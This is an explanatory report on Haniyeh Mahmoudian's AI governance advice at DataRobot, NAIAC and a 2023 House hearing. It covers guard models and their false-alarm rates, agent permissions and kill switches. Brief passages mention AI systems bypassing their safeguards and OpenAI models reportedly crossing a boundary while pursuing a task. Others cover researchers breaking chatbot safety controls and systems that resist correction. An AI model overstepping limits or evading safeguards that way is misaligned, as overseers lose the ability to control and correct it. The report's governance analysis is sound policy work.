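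Her claim that the methods exist is therefore weaker for generative AI. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that some companies weren't certain they could test their models thoroughly enough or predict when the models would fail. *Governance of Generative AI* (Taeihagh, 2025) still lists opacity and difficulties of control among the technology's main risks. Companies may be neglecting tools that work, but in some cases they don't have adequate ones.

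### Made-up answers, leaks and deepfakes

Mahmoudian's fullest published treatment of the subject is her DataRobot article *Potential Risks of Generative AI According to NAIAC*, written in October 2023 or later. She observed that the same language model can write marketing copy, translate a document or spread misinformation on a large scale. She also warned that complex systems might bypass the safeguards people set for them.

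She described a "correctness score" for dealing with wrong answers. Users give feedback on a language model's answers, and the company uses that feedback to train a second, ordinary predictive model to estimate whether a new answer is correct. The second model scores each answer, and staff can track the scores over time. This could work well where users know the subject. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and they may approve a fluent mistake, in which case the score would measure how convincing the answers are.

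She recommended using guard models to catch leaks and harmful text. These smaller models check what goes into or comes out of the main one, and can look for personal data, toxic language or a change of topic. Their usefulness depends heavily on their error rates. Suppose a company handles 100,000 messages a day, 100 of which contain sensitive data, and a guard catches 95% of the leaks but wrongly flags 1% of the safe messages. It will catch 95 leaks, miss 5 and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alerts will be real, so staff may start to ignore them. Blocking every flagged message automatically would avoid that problem, but would also stop about a thousand harmless messages a day.

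She also wanted approval before a company deploys a language model, and monitoring for questions outside its intended use. Both controls work only if the company knows about the system. An employee who pastes a confidential report into a public chatbot bypasses the approval process and the guard models. Training might prevent this, so the "people" part of her scheme arguably matters more for generative AI than it did for loan models.

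DataRobot's *Open Source AI Models*, which has no named author, made the related argument that governance should focus on each use of a model. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital has one use, while a language model can summarise patients' charts, suggest treatments and help doctors write to patients. This focus makes sense for a hospital, because a clumsy letter and a wrong treatment carry very different risks. It is also convenient for a company that sells AI software, since it puts more of the burden on the customer.

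There is less on the public record about her views on deepfakes and disclosure. The episode notes for Regulating AI's *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI with Haniyeh Mahmoudian at DataRobot* list concerns about deepfakes and democracy, the need for companies to tell end users when they use AI, and accountability at every stage of development and deployment, but they don't give her arguments. At the imaginary bank, disclosure could mean telling customers that they are chatting with a program, or telling loan applicants that a model scored their applications. Telling applicants seems more important, because they can't challenge a score they don't know about. Neither kind of disclosure would do much about deepfakes, because the people who make them usually want to deceive.

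She said less about more advanced systems. When OpenAI announced a plan in 2023 to control AI with greater-than-human abilities, she called the effort encouraging in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, but said the future uses and capabilities of such systems remained largely unknown.

### When the system can act

Most of these controls suit a system that produces a prediction or an answer for someone to read. Companies now also use agents, which can send messages, change records and run other software. MIT Sloan counts the permissions a company grants to an agent among the enacted risks, so the customer can at least control those permissions.

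An organisation using AI agents still needs clear responsibility, approval before launch and a record of decisions, but the record has to include what the agent did as well as what it wrote. The ability to intervene matters even more, and people have to be able to do it earlier. A loan officer can review a doubtful score before the bank replies to the applicant, but an agent might approve the loan, transfer the money and email the customer before anyone checks. The bank would need to limit what the agent can do and require a person's consent before any step that is hard to undo.

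Guard models that only check text work poorly here. An email confirming a loan could be polite, accurate and free of personal data even if the agent had no authority to make the loan. Correctness scores also become less useful, because no user reads and rates each intermediate step.

A later episode supports Mahmoudian's warning about safeguards and her demand for a working means of intervention. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models crossed a boundary while pursuing a task people had given them, although the company could still shut them down. But shutting an agent down is not a reliable safeguard if the company notices the problem only after the damage is done.

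### The vendor's interest

An obvious objection to this advice is that Mahmoudian worked for DataRobot, which sold the remedies. In her generative AI article, she goes straight from the risks to DataRobot's features and says the company "stands out as an industry leader". The software reseller Carahsoft advertised a webinar with her that would cover DataRobot's guardrails and fairness tools, as well as why ethics is more than unfair bias. In May 2024, DataRobot added alerts and ready-made guard models to its platform, according to BigDATAwire's *DataRobot ‘Guard Models’ Keep GenAI on the Straight and Narrow* (2024).

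Even her testimony, which promoted no DataRobot product, recommended that the Defense Department's AI include tools for explanation and risk reduction. DataRobot sold such tools and had defence customers.

This doesn't make the advice wrong. Taeihagh, an academic, also names made-up answers and leaks of sensitive information as key risks. The conflict of interest shows more clearly in the problems for which the article offers no DataRobot remedy. It suggests retraining and wage insurance for job losses and growing inequality, but the long product section that follows offers nothing for either. Guard models protect a company's own application but don't stop a stranger from using another model to spread lies. A vendor also has little reason to tell a customer that the best choice is not to use AI, although the framework's impact dimension does include that question.

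In 2021, Mahmoudian answered the buzzword charge by giving companies "the benefit of the doubt", saying they feared losing customers. Her testimony two years later suggests that this fear had not been enough.

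## What did she advise the White House and Congress to do?

As one of NAIAC's first members, Mahmoudian took part in its collective advice to the President. She also testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023. Because she spoke only for herself there, the testimony is much better evidence of her views than NAIAC's advice, though NAIAC was more likely to change policy.

### How NAIAC works

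The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Secretary to set up the committee. Congress passed the act as part of a defence bill, over President Trump's veto, and the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* dates the act January 1, 2021. In a draft report to Trump, NAIAC (2025) incorrectly credited him with signing it in December 2019.

According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department appointed 27 members in April 2022, and each was to serve on two of the five working groups the committee formed at its first meeting in May. An archived membership page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists people from varied backgrounds. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI was chair and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Other members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Jon Kleinberg, who had co-written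 one of the theorems on conflicting fairness metrics. Several members, including Mahmoudian, worked for companies that stood to gain or lose from the policies they discussed.

Under NIST's *NAIAC Charter*, the committee needs a quorum, a simple majority, to act. A federal official calls the meetings and approves their agendas, so the members can't convene on their own. The President doesn't have to follow anything the committee adopts.

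NAIAC publishes its advice as a body, so its approval of a text doesn't show that Mahmoudian wrote it or agreed with every line. Working-group lists and her own statements are better evidence of her role and views.

### The first-year report

In May 2023, NAIAC (2023) issued a first-year report with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. One recommendation was that the White House encourage federal agencies to adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or a similar process. Mahmoudian cited this recommendation in her written testimony two months later, so it is one of the few she clearly supported in public.

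The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and setting policy, "map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the risks. Under the framework, an agency that used AI to screen benefit claims would have to name who was responsible for wrongful refusals before it measured how often they happened. But the framework is voluntary, and the words "encourage" and "similar" in the recommendation left agencies considerable discretion. The recommendation was mild enough for both companies and their critics on the committee to accept.

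The same report proposed spreading the framework abroad, creating an international AI research institute in the United States, and setting up a task force to help smaller organisations adopt trustworthy AI.

### What the AI Futures group produced

NAIAC then reorganised its working groups, and NIST listed AI Futures among the new areas. Mahmoudian co-chaired the AI Futures group with Ramayya Krishnan, a management scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Its members included Clark and executives from Microsoft and Amazon.

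The group heard from experts in public on August 3, 2023, and NAIAC published its *Findings* (2023) on the potential future risks of AI in October. NIST's list of the committee's work, *NAIAC* (2025), classes these findings as "non-decisional", as distinct from formal recommendations. They are still probably the committee text closest to Mahmoudian's own views, because she reused several of their examples in her DataRobot article on generative AI.

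The argument starts with an AI system's purpose. Mahmoudian reused the example of language models, which people can use for almost any purpose. Other systems, such as a social media feed that gets clicks by showing people divisive posts, do harm while meeting a clear goal. Safeguards should limit both problems, but NAIAC pointed to evidence that people can bypass them.

NAIAC also warned in its findings that AI systems might get around their own safeguards, a warning Mahmoudian repeated. It cited a newspaper report about researchers who had broken the safety controls of ChatGPT and other chatbots. The report was good evidence that people can break these controls, but weak evidence of what an AI system would do unprompted.

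NAIAC distinguished between jobs exposed to AI and jobs lost to it. Even if a study finds that AI could do many of a worker's tasks, the worker may keep the job if the market grows, and weaker workers may gain the most from AI's help. NAIAC was concerned that inequality could rise sharply even as productivity rose, unless the government tracked the changes and offered retraining or wage insurance.

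The third finding covers the catastrophic risks of loss of control, election interference, bioweapons, cyberattacks and social polarisation. NAIAC argued that many of these are extreme forms of more familiar risks. This is persuasive for misuse, since a phishing email and an attack on a power grid may call for some of the same defences. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because a system that resists correction has a different kind of problem from an inaccurate one, and an ordinary accuracy test could miss it.

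NAIAC also separated near-term risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, from long-term ones, such as a superintelligent system acting against human values. It said that near-term harms had already appeared, but that experts disagreed about how likely the long-term risks were, when they might occur, and whether any were existential. It gave no probabilities. This uncertainty is a reason to be humble about forecasts, but it doesn't determine how much to spend now, because a government can reasonably prepare for a disaster without knowing when it will happen.

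The experts went well beyond the first-year report. They suggested making some of the AI companies' voluntary commitments compulsory, with outside verification and perhaps licences for certain systems. High-risk products would have to meet safety standards before sale, and there would be "kill switches" for rogue systems. Some research on malicious use and loss of control would be classified. NAIAC presented most of these as suggestions from experts, so Mahmoudian didn't necessarily want them.

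The full committee took a more guarded line in NAIAC's two-sentence *Statement* (2023) on existential risk. It said that arguments about such risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's benefits. The statement doesn't dismiss existential risk, but it gives no reasons and names no working group, so it does not establish Mahmoudian's own position. The subject was within the committee's remit. Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) pointed out that NAIAC's topics under the law include progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks.

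### Safety, procurement and civil rights

NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety argued mainly that safety depends on where and how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A system can make no technical error and still help a criminal write phishing messages. NAIAC cited a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations tested what a system could do, while few examined how people interact with it or how it affects society. It also called the evidence for catastrophic risks largely speculative at the time. It wanted the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched in November 2023, to study both immediate harms and advanced systems.

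This resembles Mahmoudian's complaint that people reduce AI ethics to bias. But a different working group, on rights, trust and safety, helped prepare the document, and she is not among its named contributors.

Her link to the procurement recommendations is a little stronger. She complained to Congress about slow government purchasing in July 2023, and NAIAC adopted a recommendation on "AI's Procurement Challenge" that October and another on procurement in May 2024. The timing may be a coincidence, since the complaint is a common one.

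Other recommendations from 2024 would have made agencies more open about their use of AI. NAIAC wanted public policies and summary reports for high-risk systems, and narrower exceptions to agencies' public AI inventories. It also addressed data and privacy protections for civil rights. Such protections can conflict with Mahmoudian's fairness tests, because collecting the group records the tests need creates a privacy risk.

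In September 2024, NAIAC addressed field testing of AI tools for law enforcement. Field tests matter because a face-recognition system that works on clear photographs may fail on dim security footage. Mahmoudian wasn't a member of NAIAC's separate subcommittee on law enforcement, so there is little reason to credit her with this work.

### The House hearing

Mahmoudian testified alongside Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three wanted the military to adopt AI faster, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Man and Machine* (2024).

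Mahmoudian told the subcommittee that the military was not her area of expertise. Most of her examples were about support work, such as defending networks and preventing injuries. According to her written testimony, muscle and joint injuries cause more than 10 million days of restricted duty a year among active-duty soldiers, and sensors could help by detecting fatigue early. She asked for AI training at all levels, a governance framework for the Defense Department, and quicker procurement with proper evaluation.

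Representative Ro Khanna asked what the department should add to its existing ethics principles. She replied that it had to put them into practice. Staff needed to learn what each principle meant for the systems they worked on, and governance processes needed measurements that reflected the principles. This was probably her most useful answer, because a principle such as "traceable" changes very little until somebody decides which records a system must keep and who will read them.

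When Representative Nick LaLota asked about the risks, she named falling behind in military AI and called for more research. She later told another member that safety research had to proceed in parallel with capabilities research. She made the same point about AGI after Khanna reported Elon Musk's prediction that it was five or six years away. She thought the field was heading in that direction, but "obviously, not in 5 years". Those five years end in July 2028, so it is too early to judge her forecast.

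Her answers on international cooperation were less detailed. She supported working with allies, mentioned the upcoming AI summit in Britain, and wanted countries outside the main alliances to develop AI in line with American aims. When Representative Andy Kim asked whether the world needed a treaty, she agreed that countries had to work together but didn't say what an agreement should require.

Wang's main concern was data, which he called "the ammunition in an AI war". He said the department produced 22 terabytes a day and wasted most of it, and he wanted a central store. He also pressed repeatedly for testing before deployment, so Mahmoudian was not the only witness to ask for scrutiny. Both worked for companies that sold some of what they recommended.

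Mahmoudian differed more sharply from Kitchen, who thought the government should manage AI's problems because looking for a perfect solution would waste a strategic opportunity. He considered guardrails important but didn't want the military to have to satisfy them before it could begin adopting AI. Mahmoudian wanted evaluation and governance to be part of adoption from the start.

The chairman, Mike Gallagher, ended by asking each witness to explain AI to his 96-year-old grandmother. Wang compared it with the atomic bomb, and Kitchen talked about national strength. Mahmoudian said AI was already part of daily life and should preserve civil liberties and civil rights.

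### Do speed and scrutiny conflict?

Mahmoudian answered that standard evaluations save time. She said business buyers also lose time on long trials, and that the process can go much faster if everyone follows the same procedure.

Suppose it takes six months to design a good test and two months to run it. Ten purchases would take 80 months of work if each needed its own test design, but 26 if they shared one. The first purchase would still take eight months, so the benefit depends on buying many similar systems. A test for a fatigue sensor would be of little use for a system that identifies targets, although both could share rules on documentation and approval.

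She also wrote that slow procurement leaves the military with obsolete tools, which need retraining because the data has changed. A standard test would be especially useful for these tools, since a retrained model is in effect a new one and should be tested again.

Mahmoudian said that AI could decide by itself where the stakes were low, as in recommending a film, but that people must make lethal decisions. Representative Matt Gaetz thought this would limit how widely the military could deploy AI. She replied that a robust governance process could apply to any use and so need not be an obstacle. Her reply addresses the time it takes to approve a system, but not the time people spend overseeing it afterwards. If an officer needs five minutes to review each decision, 1,000 decisions take more than 80 hours. That delay may be worth accepting for lethal uses.

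In the draft report for Trump, NAIAC later suggested a shared federal framework for testing AI models, which was close to her idea of common evaluations. The framework would be modelled on FedRAMP, a programme that sets common security standards for the cloud services agencies use.

### Her views on regulation

Mahmoudian had wanted common rules since at least 2021. At the hearing, she said the amount of oversight should depend on the risk. The findings from her working group's hearing describe the same approach more fully. Experts there wanted regulators to judge risk by how AI is used, and to keep the rules flexible because the technology changes faster than the law.

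The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, also places heavier duties on high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Those duties cover areas such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and overlap heavily with the governance Mahmoudian recommended. A company that already assesses its own projects, as DataRobot did, has less reason to worry about such a law and may even sell more software because of it.

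Use-based rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee every use. Flexible rules are also hard for companies to prepare for, because their duties keep changing. Unlike Mahmoudian, Kitchen told the subcommittee that the EU was deliberately constraining American technology, and that allies with incompatible rules would struggle to fight together.

### What became of the advice

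Under President Biden, federal policy moved closer to NAIAC's advice. In a summary of its impact, NAIAC (2024) listed the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, and the adoption of the NIST framework across agencies. Officials were already working on both, so it is hard to know how much credit the committee deserves. Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, and NAIAC endorsed it the next month.

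Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. Eight days later, NAIAC approved its draft report to him, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The members appealed to his interest in American competitiveness and cited his first-term orders on AI. They still asked for international use of the NIST framework and continued work on bias in federal systems. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reported that it was unclear how receptive he would be.

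Much of the governance Mahmoudian favoured survived the change of president. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies but kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and human oversight in high-impact uses. However, the Trump administration put less emphasis on fairness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, along with those to misinformation and climate change.

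The AI Safety Institute fared worse. NAIAC had told Trump that the institute's budget of about $10 million needed a significant increase. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that as of November 2026 the institute's successor still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. DataRobot had joined the institute's consortium of companies and researchers in 2024. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has since renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "safety" from the title, and that it will focus on measurement, adoption and innovation.

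The idea of making voluntary commitments compulsory had also made little progress by September 2026, when Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

Mahmoudian's term on NAIAC ran until April 2025, according to the archived membership page, which is better evidence than The Org's profile, where the role is still listed as current. Nearly all the other original members' terms ended that month, and four people appointed in September 2024 have terms until September 2027.

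NAIAC still exists, but it appears to be dormant. In July 2026, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* showed no scheduled meetings, invited nominations and offered a list of current members only on request. FindLaw's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* shows that the law exempts NAIAC from the section of the Federal Advisory Committee Act under which such panels normally expire, so it can remain dormant for a long time. Congress could revive or change it. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says that the House committee will consider reauthorising the National AI Initiative Act.

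Trump has meanwhile sought advice on AI's risks elsewhere, commissioning a report from his science and technology advisers. A new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).
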